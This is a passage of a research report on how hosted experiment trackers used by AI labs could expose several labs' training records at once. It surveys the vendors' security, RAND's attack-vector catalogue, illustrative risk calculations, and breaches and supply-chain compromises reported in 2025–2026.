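The OpenAI figure is the least certain. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. Denain and Wu warn that spending isn't the same as computation, since chips sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, final runs would account for most of the spending only if the estimate of their share were several times too low. Spending has grown since then, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion.

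A rival couldn't save all of this. It would still have to generate its own synthetic data, for example, and test that the borrowed ideas work on its own systems. Denain and Wu argue that a company that learns from the leaders what works could copy their results for a fraction of the original cost, and would therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its main video models. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't settle the matter.

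Some insights can be used without a large budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and deployment methods, because small teams can apply them cheaply to models that anyone can download. The risk from these methods is less about competition than about who gains dangerous abilities. For a related reason, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how developers could protect algorithmic secrets as well as model weights in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development.

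### Why the records may be worth less than they seem

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a thief needs enough compute, data and engineering skill to use a training recipe, though one without them could sell it to someone better equipped. Outside analysts estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek, often cited as proof that clever methods can replace money, has spent well over $500 million on hardware. The $5.6 million it reported for its V3 model covered the compute for the final training run but not earlier research and experiments.

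Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to the scale of training. The compute of top models grew about 5,000-fold over the period they studied. Differences between companies explained 14 to 18% of the variation in performance across models. By their estimate, ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. A stolen insight that doubled its effective compute would raise it to about 56%.

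For smaller models, though, the same study found large differences in efficiency. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much, as small developers did. Even within the same company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after the researchers allowed for release date and compute. A company that wants cheap, capable small models would therefore have more to gain from a competitor's records than one trying to build the largest model in the world. However, the study can't separate the effect of algorithms from that of good data, skilled engineers or training on a larger model's answers, and a tracker would capture only part of these.

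The study's results stop at March 2025, and they may understate how much insights contribute at the frontier. A lab can use 5,000 times more compute only if it knows how to keep a run that large stable, and the regression attributes the resulting gain to scale.

Some improvements also become more valuable as compute increases. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), recent research has found that much algorithmic progress raises the scaling exponent itself. If a new method raised the exponent in the example above from 0.155 to 0.170 and changed nothing else, using it would be equivalent to having 1.25 times as much compute at 10*C* and almost twice as much at 1,000*C*. Such a method would be worth most to another large lab, which might be a customer of the same tracker.

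Internal names can also limit what a rival learns. A config entry might read "attention: kestrel-4" or "data: blend-17", and a rival would need the lab's code or staff to understand it. The rival could still see from the results how much better kestrel-4 did than kestrel-3, but not what made it better. It could look for clues in the uncommitted code changes, the printed output or a researcher's notes, though this takes skill and may fail. Numbers such as the learning rate, the layer count and the batch size are harder to disguise, because the program needs them to run.

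### How quickly insights spread anyway

Many secrets spread without theft. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct ideas from public hints. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade other labs to work on it. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, several labs had their own within months, some with much less training compute. The Epoch AI article also repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

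Outside language models, the same article describes how academics built RoseTTAFold, a counterpart to DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, within seven months and with little public information. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The details of AlphaFold 2 came out on the same day as the academics' paper. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses similar examples to argue that governments shouldn't rely on restricting information, because other researchers can reproduce breakthroughs from very little.

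Buck and Anders estimated how far into the future a well-connected outsider would have to see to be as well informed as an employee of a leading AI company. Their median guess was 2.5 months, which corresponds to about $100 million on a $500 million run in the table above. The match is loose, because they were asking what helps to make AI go well, and they considered algorithms the least important part of what insiders know. They also doubt that companies have much "secret sauce", partly because models with public weights aren't far behind the others, although the public models may have learned partly from the closed models' answers.

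The leading labs also seem to be close together. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, and judged the gap between labs to be a few months. Epoch AI expects any new frontier ability to be widely available in open models in less than a year. If insights age this fast, old tracker records would be worth little. A thief would also need time to use fresh ones. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

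Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the opposite case by comparing insights with weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it at once but gets only that model, whereas an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward. In their example, a rival that learned about RLHF before its inventors described it publicly would not have gained a finished model, but could have made each of its later language models much more useful.

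Model weights also lose value, since open models will probably match them within a year. Whether a stolen insight is worth more than stolen weights depends on how long the rival would otherwise have gone without the insight. Suppose the rival does one $500 million run a year, and a stolen method halves the compute cost. The theft saves $250 million if competitors would have discovered the method within ten months anyway, and $750 million if it would have stayed secret for three years.

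Major ideas rarely seem to stay secret for three years, but the known cases aren't a fair sample, because nobody outside a company can count the ideas that never got out. Mertens and colleagues found that some companies were consistently more efficient than others over about two and a half years, which would be odd if every useful technique spread within months. According to the model in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), people who can see the current best solution can improve it in small steps, while everyone else has to beat something they can't see. Under that model, a rival with a lab's latest config could improve it in small steps.

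Access to a tracker could also let a rival start copying a result before it was announced. The quick copies of o1 came after OpenAI had announced it. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI had the underlying work by November 2023, ten months before the release. They have also heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors knew about it. Someone reading the relevant run records that winter would have had most of a year's start on the labs that later caught up in months. A single stolen copy of the records would have become outdated, but an intruder who kept access would have seen each new experiment as it ran.

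## How could one intrusion expose several labs at once?

To get several labs' records in one intrusion, an attacker has to break into something the labs share, because a password stolen from one lab usually exposes only that lab. With a hosted tracker, the shared target could be the vendor's database, its staff accounts, the logging library that every customer installs, or another company that the vendor depends on.

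### What each point of failure exposes

| Point of failure | Customers on the shared system | Dedicated copies | Self-managed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's leaked API key or hijacked account | That customer only | That customer only | That customer only |
| A flaw in the separation between tenants | Possibly all | None | None |
| The vendor's cloud credentials or staff accounts | Possibly all | Possibly all | None |
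| A tampered release of the logging library | All that install it | All that install it | All that install it |
| A supplier of the vendor | Depends on what the supplier holds | Depends on what the supplier holds | Usually none |

An API key is a secret string that lets a program act as a particular user. A training job needs one to send data to a tracker, so a large lab may have copies on hundreds of machines. Someone who gets a key or takes over a researcher's account can see whatever that researcher can see, which may be most of the lab's work. That access doesn't extend to other customers' records unless the researcher also belongs to another customer's team, as a consultant might.

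An intruder with a Weights and Biases administrator's login could open the records of several customers, because the company runs both its shared system and its dedicated copies in cloud accounts that it controls. The number of customers exposed would depend on how the company divides its administrators' powers.

The logging library runs on the customer's side, inside the training program and usually with the same permissions, so a tampered version could read whatever the program can read, including the training data and checkpoints. It could expose far more than the tracker's records, and it would also affect customers who run their own copy of the service. A lab that fixes the version of every package it uses wouldn't install the bad release automatically, so the damage would depend on how many customers updated before somebody noticed.

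Weights and Biases rents servers from Google Cloud and keeps the records of Weave, its product for AI applications, in ClickHouse Cloud, a hosted database service. According to its undated support page *Can W&B team members see my data?*, customers on the shared system sign in through their employers' systems using Auth0, an outside login service. Suppliers like these have many other clients, so two labs that use different trackers may still depend on the same supplier.

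### How Weights and Biases separates its customers

Weights and Biases promises "data isolation, down to the team level" on its multi-tenant service. According to its documentation for Weave, one shared group of database servers stores the records of all Weave users on the service, and shared programs process them. To keep users' data separate, these programs apply what Weights and Biases calls a security context whenever they read or write data for a user. An earlier version of the documentation says this context consists of the user's organisation, team and project. The company's older run tracker may have a different design.

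According to Langfuse's *Security FAQ*, Langfuse, a competing product that also records what AI applications do, attaches a project identifier to every record and lets users read only the projects they belong to. Suppose a database like this stores rows from labs A and B in the same table. When a researcher at lab A opens a chart, the software requests the rows with lab A's identifier. The same request without the identifier would return lab B's rows too. Keeping the labs' data separate therefore depends on every part of the software filtering by identifier correctly every time.

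A dedicated copy doesn't depend on that condition to keep competitors apart, because there is only one customer in the database.

Weights and Biases' *Security* makes customers responsible for adding and removing users within their own organisation. Customers can also assign roles that limit what each person sees, restrict a sensitive project to chosen people, and give automated programs accounts that cover one team. These controls reduce the damage from a stolen account but can't protect a customer from a flaw on the vendor's side.

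The company encrypts all stored data. For Weave it uses "cloud-native encryption", which usually means that the cloud provider creates and stores the keys and automatically decrypts the data for approved software. This protects customers if someone steals a disk, but does little against an intruder with the company's credentials, because the database decrypts data for the intruder as it would for the service.

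Some cloud services let customers hold their own encryption keys. Langfuse doesn't, and Amazon manages the keys Langfuse uses. A customer with its own key could cut off access after a breach. But the service would still need the key to load charts, so the key wouldn't hide records from an intruder already inside the running service.

Staff at Weights and Biases can read customers' data. With the user's permission, "key engineers and support staff" look at logged values to debug problems, and audit logs record the access. The company tells customers who want complete protection from its employees to run the software on their own infrastructure, which suggests that rules and logs are the main restraint on staff in the hosted service.

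Weights and Biases' *Security*, an index of support questions, mentions a bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report security flaws. The multi-tenant service also has a SOC 2 Type 2 certification, which means an independent auditor tested the company's security controls over several months.

### What an outsider cannot check

Langfuse advises customers to ask whether a vendor's tenant isolation is "explicit, consistently enforced, and independently tested". Customers can check whether it is explicit by reading the documentation, but consistent enforcement depends on code and settings that only the vendor can see in full. For independent testing, customers rely on an auditor's report, which vendors often share only under a confidentiality agreement. The report covers the controls the auditor examined during a past period, so it would miss a flaw introduced later. Langfuse tests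 its tenant isolation once a year, so a flaw introduced just after one test could go untested for almost twelve months.

Public documents also leave open several questions about Weights and Biases:

- how many employees count as "key" staff
- whether software stops an employee from opening records without permission, or only company policy does
- whether one administrator's account can open more than one dedicated copy
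- how long backups keep records that a customer has deleted
- who reviews the audit logs, and how often

Some of these answers may be in contracts or documents that the company gives to large customers. A lab that isn't a customer, or a government trying to estimate the risk to a whole industry, would have to ask. Neither could easily find out which competing labs share a database.

### Where these paths appear in RAND's catalogue

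Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining algorithmic insights without authorisation. They range from reading a screen over someone's shoulder to seizing a building by military force. Thirty-eight come from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, and six are new.

The catalogue doesn't name experiment trackers. Under "vendors with access to information", it lists cloud providers, collaboration tools such as Slack, GitHub and Notion, security tools that can read a company's code, and contractors. Its closest references are to monitoring systems, among the services a lab uses, and artifact repositories, among the sensitive parts of its development systems. The summary on RAND's website also includes "experimental systems" among the places where insights reside. The vendor list only gives examples, and a hosted tracker fits the description at least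 as well as Slack does. An intruder would have to search a chat archive for a training recipe, whereas a tracker stores it as a labelled record next to its results.

The RAND researchers asked 20 experts which classes of attacker could use each vector. The classes differ in people, time and money.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
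| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a major state | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than the rest of class 3, but they already have access. An employee of the tracker vendor would be in a similar position, even if they had never worked for the lab.

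The next table matches each point of failure with the closest vectors.

| Point of failure | Closest vectors in RAND's list | What the experts concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked key or hijacked account | Exposed credentials; social engineering (tricking people) | Feasible even for class 1 |
| Flaw in tenant separation | Bypassing access controls; incorrect configuration | Incorrect configuration is feasible even for class 1; no separate finding for bypassing |
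| Vendor's credentials or staff | Vendors with access to information; bribes | Recruiting or manipulating people is highly feasible for all classes; no separate finding for vendors |
| Tampered library | Code incorporated into the codebase | Software attacks of this type are feasible even for class 1 |
| Vendor's supplier | Services and equipment the organisation uses | As above for software; tampering with hardware is much harder for classes 1 and 2 |

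The researchers also list AI assistants that can access more data than their users can. An agent built into a tracker, such as CoreWeave's ARIA, could be one of these.

Weak attackers do well in these ratings because they mostly exploit mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes programmers save to GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a key, and finding one takes more patience than skill. A leaked secret would normally expose one lab, but a tampered library could reach many, and the experts also rated that method highly for every class of attacker.

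Strong attackers have more ways to reach the vendor itself. They can buy flaws that the software's makers don't know about, which sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up a class 2 attacker's budget, while a class 4 group could afford several. RAND judged in a 2024 report that ordinary commercial security couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Hosted trackers are connected to the internet, and so are most of the alternatives a lab might use.

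These ratings are rough. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted to a five-point scale, and only one of the 20 had expertise in supply chain attacks. The published report describes the main findings but doesn't give the score for each method. The experts also judged whether an attacker *could* use a method, not how often it would succeed against a particular company. A real operation usually combines several methods, so an amateur who can manage one step may fail at the next.

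### Ten labs with separate trackers, or one vendor

At the fourth of RAND's five protection levels, a lab should remove or minimize databases shared between its most sensitive projects, to avoid "correlated compromises". Competing labs that use the same hosted tracker can have the same problem. A simple calculation with invented percentages shows how sharing a tracker changes the risk.

Suppose ten labs each run their own tracker, and each has a 5% chance per year of an intruder copying its records. On average, intruders copy 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 sets of records a year. If the intrusions are independent, the chance that all ten labs have their records copied in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

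Now suppose all ten labs move to one vendor with a 2% chance per year of an intrusion that exposes every lab's records. The average exposure falls to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 sets of records a year, but the chance that all ten labs' records are exposed together rises to 2% a year.

Over ten years with separate trackers, the labs would lose five sets of records on average, and the chance of at least one loss would be over 99%. With the shared vendor, there is an 82% chance that no lab loses anything and an 18% chance that all ten lose their records together at least once.

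A specialist vendor could plausibly have a lower yearly risk of intrusion than a lab running its own tracker. The vendor can fix a flaw once for all its customers, and Weights and Biases has engineers on duty around the clock. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that research teams often put convenience and collaboration ahead of prompt updates, so a tracker that a few researchers installed years ago may be an easy target.

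Each lab in the example is better off with the vendor, since 2% is less than 5%. The extra danger comes from losing all the records together. A thief with ten sets could compare the labs' results and combine the best methods from each, although the sets would overlap because leading labs do similar work. A government worried about a foreign rival might therefore prefer a few scattered losses to one complete loss, even though no single lab has a reason to pay extra to keep its records separate from the others'.

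The vendor's advantage also depends on where the original 5% came from, because moving to a vendor removes the risk of running a server badly but not the risk of researchers leaking their keys.

| Part of the 5% that comes from keys and accounts | Risk per lab with the vendor | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | About 3% | 0.3 |
| 3 points | About 5% | 0.5 |
| 4 points | About 6% | 0.6 |

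If keys and accounts make up more than three of the five points, the labs lose more records on average after the move. This case is plausible, because RAND's experts considered using exposed credentials feasible for every class of attacker.

The vendor's 2% yearly chance of an intrusion may also rise as it gains customers, because a group that wouldn't spend $10 million to reach one lab might spend it to reach ten. But an intruder might copy only some customers' records before the vendor noticed. If the average intrusion exposed half the customers' records, the vendor's part of the average loss would fall to 0.1 sets a year.

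### What dedicated copies do to the sum

Suppose half of the vendor's 2% risk comes from the shared database and half from everything else the customers share, such as staff accounts, the logging library and suppliers. If each lab has its own copy of the database, the database risk becomes ten separate risks of 1%, but the risk from everything else they share stays at 1%.

| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Chance that at least one lab loses its records | Chance that all ten do |
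|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate trackers | 0.5 | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| One shared system | 0.2 | 2% | 2% |
| Ten dedicated copies from one vendor | 0.2 | 10% | 1% |

In this example, dedicated copies leave the average loss unchanged but halve the chance of a complete loss. The chance of a single loss rises, because an intruder has ten databases to try. Dedicated copies would help more if the vendor gave each one its own administrators and credentials, since a stolen staff account would then open only one copy. If one administrator can open all ten, the risk they share does not change.

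The figure of 1 in 10 trillion is also far too low for labs that run their own trackers, because several of them may use the same open-source program or cloud provider. If there were even a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a flaw in something they share exposed all ten labs, the risk of a complete loss would be about a tenth of the risk with dedicated copies.

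## What do past leaks and breaches show?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an intruder copying several labs' run records from a hosted experiment tracker. But some AI companies have leaked keys to their trackers, and intruders have broken into two companies that sell trackers. The closest known case of research data leaving through a shared supplier is the October 2026 breach of Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies.

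### Incidents at companies that make trackers

The known incidents at Weights and Biases are outages. For example, Pingoru's *Weights & Biases incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice, reports that a database misconfiguration caused errors in certain projects in February 2026. Nothing suggests that the mistake let one customer see another's records.

Comet and Lightning AI, two of the vendors Neptune pointed its departing customers to, had both disclosed intrusions by mid-November 2026. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an intruder used an idle account to get into Opik, Comet's tool for testing and monitoring AI applications, and took 29 keys. Opik is separate from Comet's experiment tracker, and there is no public sign that the intruder reached any run records.

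Lightning AI disclosed an incident on 15 October and blamed it on an attacker obtaining credentials. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine platforms that disclosed incidents that month, and the count had reached 15 by the time iTnews published *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. According to public accounts, the attackers mainly wanted environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, where developers often keep passwords and keys. They looked above all for keys to commercial AI models.

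Teams that run their own tracker have faced similar attacks. Arghire reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (2026) that in August 2026 hackers were trying to steal credentials by exploiting a critical flaw in MLflow, the open-source tracker. The flaw let an outsider make an MLflow server send requests to internal addresses and extract sensitive information.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

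A company that loses research secrets may not tell the public. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of the theft only in July 2024, from *The New York Times*. Laws on reporting data breaches mostly cover personal information, so if an intruder stole only loss curves and configs from a tracker vendor, the vendor's contracts might require it to tell its customers, but it might not have to tell anyone else.

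The vendor may not notice the theft. Several of the 2026 intrusions came to light because an outsider alerted the vendor. An AI provider told Comet about unusual activity, and Wiz, a cloud security company, alerted Northflank, an application hosting platform, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

Stolen keys attract attention because thieves use them and someone else is billed. Read and McCarthy traced one key that made about 800,000 calls to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours. A thief who copies run records doesn't need to do anything noticeable afterwards.

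Heavy misuse can look like normal work. Attackers stole a key that gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access to a developer's models. They used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR said it had trouble distinguishing the attackers' activity from that of its own researchers, who also made many calls. A lab's researchers download run records all day, so a thief using a researcher's account would be at least as hard to spot.

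A rough calculation shows how much we can infer from a clean record. Suppose five hosted trackers have each been in business for five years, for a total of 25 vendor-years. The table shows, for different levels of risk, the chance that the public would have heard of no serious theft.

| Yearly risk per vendor | If every theft becomes public | If half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 78% |
| 5% | 28% | 53% |
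| 10% | 7% | 28% |

If every theft became public, a clean record would be strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year. If only half did, the same record would be unsurprising even if the risk were 5%. The record is therefore compatible with the 2% used in the ten-lab example above, but it can't confirm that figure.

### Leaked keys and open servers

There is much better evidence about customers leaking their own keys. In November 2025, Wiz published a scan of the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. According to its *Exposure Report*, 65% of the companies on GitHub, or about 30, had leaked secrets that Wiz could verify.

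Wiz searched further than the usual scanners do. A key deleted from a file remains in the file's earlier versions, so Wiz read the full history of each project, including since-deleted copies that other people had made. It also read the logs of automated jobs and the short code snippets that people share on GitHub. It identified employees through their followers, contributions and matching accounts on other sites, and searched their personal projects too. One company with 14 members on GitHub had leaked a secret even though it had no public projects of its own, while Wiz found no leak at another company with 60 public projects.

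Weights and Biases keys were among the most common AI-related secrets Wiz found, though it didn't publish a count. Several employees at one company, which didn't allow Wiz to name it, had leaked such keys. Wiz said the keys "leaked the training data for many private models". By "training data", Wiz may have meant datasets that the company had uploaded to the tracker as artifacts or, more loosely, the records of training runs. Either way, a few careless employees had exposed a large part of the company's research to anybody who found the keys. An exposed Hugging Face token at the same company gave access to about 1,000 private models.

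Wiz sells protection against leaks like these, so it has an interest in alarming results. It tested what the keys could open and didn't report that anyone had stolen the data. But almost half of its warnings to companies either didn't arrive or got no reply, so some of the keys may have kept working.

Vendors can leak keys too. LangChain makes LangSmith, a service that records what AI applications do, and Wiz found several LangSmith keys in LangChain's code. Some had permission to manage LangChain's own organisation on the service. Wiz didn't report that any of the keys gave access to customers' records.

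Each of these keys opens one company's account, but a thief could collect several companies' records by repeating Wiz's scan. The thief would not have to break into a tracker vendor, and the vendor would see only a series of logins with valid keys.

In 2025 the security engineer Charan Akiri found thousands of machine-learning tools, some belonging to large technology companies, that anyone on the internet could use. He told 404 Media (*Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone*) that the exposed data can include models, training datasets and hyperparameters. A team that moves from a hosted tracker to one it runs itself therefore has to get the login settings right, which many teams evidently fail to do.

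### Fireworks AI and its customers

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, which has over 10,000 customers including Cursor and Notion, discovered that an intruder had used internal company credentials to get into some customer accounts. According to Infobae, Fireworks said in its first bulletin that the intruder had read environment variables belonging to evaluation jobs, and that the company had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

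On 9 November Fireworks revised this to say that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The incomplete models were presumably partway through training. One set of stolen credentials had exposed datasets and half-trained models for more than one customer, and experiment trackers can hold both as artifacts.

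Fireworks also disclosed that, in a separate intrusion on 24 October, someone broke in through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines and ran an unauthorised program on them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers reached billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files. Fireworks' customers were also relying on the security of its cloud provider, and most of them probably didn't know which provider that was.

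Notion's experience shows how slowly the facts can reach a customer. UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about the intrusion, and it seemed to involve only synthetic test data.
- On 3 November Notion cut its connection and deleted its files from Fireworks' systems.
- On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have real customer records.
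- On 8 November the two companies had a confirmed list of what the intruders had taken.

The list contained transcripts of chats with Notion's AI from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no names or workspace identifiers, but they contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords. The confirmed list came fifteen days after the intrusion. During that time, a lab in Notion's position would not have known whether a competitor had its data.

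### Other suppliers with many customers

The August 2026 attack on Metabase, a service that companies connect to their databases to make charts and reports, resembles a tracker breach in a different way. An attacker found a flaw that gave outsiders administrator access to a customer's copy of Metabase without a login. With that access, the attacker could steal the stored credentials for the connected databases and export the data. Help Net Security's *Metabase zero-day exploited to access Framework customer data* (2026) reports that Framework, a laptop maker, Tally, which makes online forms, and Kilo Code, an AI coding platform, told their users that the attacker had reached their data.

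Metabase customers have separate copies of the software, much like the dedicated copies that tracker vendors sell, but this didn't protect them because every copy of the affected versions had the same flaw. The ten-lab example above assumed that intrusions into dedicated copies were independent. If they all exploited the same flaw, the chance of all ten labs losing their records would rise from 1% to 2% a year, the same as on a shared system. The attacker would still have to break into the copies one by one, which gives the vendor some time to install a fix.

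The breach of Railway, an application-hosting platform, shows how an intruder can get past encryption. According to iTnews, the attack began on 20 October 2026 with an unknown flaw in the machines that prepare customers' applications to run. The intruder took a credential meant only for minor tasks, but an internal system trusted it, which let the intruder copy the company's source code. In the code, the intruder found a misconfigured permission and used it to reach a machine holding a credential that could decrypt customers' environment variables. Railway evicted the intruder the next day.

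Brev, Nvidia's cloud platform for developers, had unauthorised activity for 16 days in October. The intruders may have accessed the keys customers use to log in to their machines, though Nvidia found no evidence of misuse (Tom's Hardware, *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*).

Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor AI applications, is closer to a tracker. In May 2026 it learned that hackers had got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts, which held the keys its customers use to call AI models, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Braintrust told all its customers to replace their keys. At that point it had contacted only one affected customer and had found no sign of wider exposure, according to TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*.

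The November 2025 breach of Mixpanel, a web analytics company, is the clearest case of a supplier exposing a leading AI lab. SiliconANGLE reported that hackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a deceptive text message. OpenAI said the hackers obtained limited analytics data about some users of its API, the service through which programs call its models, but no chats, API requests, passwords or keys.

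| Supplier | Customers affected | What intruders reached | Research data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | A "limited number" of over 10,000 | Keys, billing details, datasets, incomplete models | Yes, for some |
| Metabase, August 2026 | At least three | Contact details, password hashes, Slack access tokens | None reported |
| Railway, October 2026 | About 100,000 workspaces | Environment variables, tokens for linked accounts | None reported |
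| Nvidia's Brev, October 2026 | Not disclosed | Possibly login keys | Not disclosed |
| Braintrust, May 2026 | One confirmed | Keys for AI models | None reported |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Several, including OpenAI | Analytics data on users | No |

Hugging Face, where many labs keep private models and datasets, has had two known intrusions. In mid-2024 it disclosed that someone had got into Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and might have read some of the secrets stored there. In July 2026 an intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it was still checking whether customers' data was involved.

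METR also came close to a more serious loss than the $600,000 in credits. A bug in its public website for reading AI agents' transcripts could have let visitors query METR's database and reach unpublished evaluation data. METR had also accidentally loaded sensitive data about models into that database. An independent researcher reported the bug, which attackers had apparently missed when they probed the same part of the site earlier. An organisation that tests unreleased models can hold facts about them that their developer would keep from rivals, so its database can be as sensitive as a tracker's.

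### Tampered packages

Attackers have also tampered with software that AI developers install. In April 2026 someone published two malicious releases of PyTorch Lightning, Lightning AI's library for organising model training. In its advisory, *PYSEC 2026 508* (2026), OSV told users to delete versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, return to 2.6.1, and replace every credential that the affected machines might have exposed. PyTorch Lightning runs inside the training program, as a tracker's logging library does, so this attack closely resembles the case of the tampered library considered earlier.

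LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs call many companies' AI models, has been compromised at least twice. Attackers used one of these compromises to steal data from more than 2,500 organisations, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, was among the companies that said a LiteLLM compromise had affected them.

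In October 2026, an attacker published a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to a file containing a master key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May. The company removed the file but didn't revoke the key, and the attacker used it months later to get control of LiteLLM's code. The malicious version was available for about two hours, and people downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of publishing it, the attacker was testing stolen logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

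The number of downloads overstates the number of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. After a LiteLLM compromise, the tracker vendor Comet checked the download logs of over 50 code projects and found that two automated jobs had installed a malicious version. Both jobs had access only to test credentials, so Comet lost no customer data. If either job had held production credentials, the compromised package could have given attackers access to Comet's production systems.

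### Theft by employees

An employee carried out the best-documented theft of research property from an AI company, without a break-in or an outside supplier. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While pursuing business in China, he took thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers. He copied text from internal files into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account.

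Ding's method took no special skill because he already had access. An employee with access to a tracker would find it even easier, since Weights and Biases lets users export reports as PDFs with the charts included.

The 2023 theft from OpenAI's forum is evidence that an outsider can also get valuable research information from outside the training infrastructure. OpenAI said the intruder didn't reach the systems where it builds its models. A forum can supply the reasoning that trackers often lack, so someone who stole the contents of both would have most of the information a new employee gets in the first months.

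### What carries over to trackers

The criminals behind most of the 2026 breaches wanted AI access to resell. Trackers interest them because customers may store access keys there or print them in a run's output. Criminals looking for keys can also take research data. Investigators linked the early October breach at Fireworks to a financially motivated group, and some Fireworks customers lost datasets and incomplete models along with their keys.

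Most of these intruders reached only a small share of the supplier's customers, but a small share can include many AI developers. At Railway, the intruder could decrypt the variables of at most 1.85% of workspaces, but favoured customers with many stored variables and picked out variables whose names matched AI providers. An intruder who carefully chose the same share of Weights and Biases' roughly 1,400 customers could take the records of 25 foundation model builders.

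Trackers differ most in how a victim can recover. After nearly every breach above, the supplier told customers to replace their keys, and a stolen key is worthless once its owner has revoked it. A lab can change its tracker password within minutes of hearing about a breach, but it can't revoke a training recipe or anything else the thief copied from its records, and that information stays valuable until other labs find out the same things.

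## What changes when the service gets a new owner?

A sale can change who may lawfully read a tracker's records, what the owner would gain by reading them, how many people and systems handle them, and what happens to them if the service closes. CoreWeave kept Weights and Biases open and joined it to its own products, so the tracker's customers mainly have to consider access and exposure. OpenAI wanted Neptune for its own researchers, so Neptune's other customers had to leave and trust the company to delete what they left behind.

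### Customers had no say in the CoreWeave sale

CoreWeave announced its purchase of Weights and Biases in March 2025 and completed it on 5 May. Early reports put the price at about $1.7 billion, while Riley later gave about $1.4 billion. On completion, CoreWeave promised that customers could still choose any deployment option, infrastructure provider or AI model. A lab that trained its models in Amazon's data centres, for example, could keep doing so and keep logging to Weights and Biases. The promise did not limit what CoreWeave could do with the records.

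Weights and Biases' *Master Service Agreement* (2024), the standard contract from the year before the sale, let either side transfer the contract without the other's consent as part of an acquisition. The previous year's version, *Master Services Agreement* (2023), let a customer leave early only if the company broke the contract and didn't fix the breach within 30 days, or became insolvent. A customer that disliked the new owner could stop uploading and delete its runs, but it would have to keep paying until its subscription ended.

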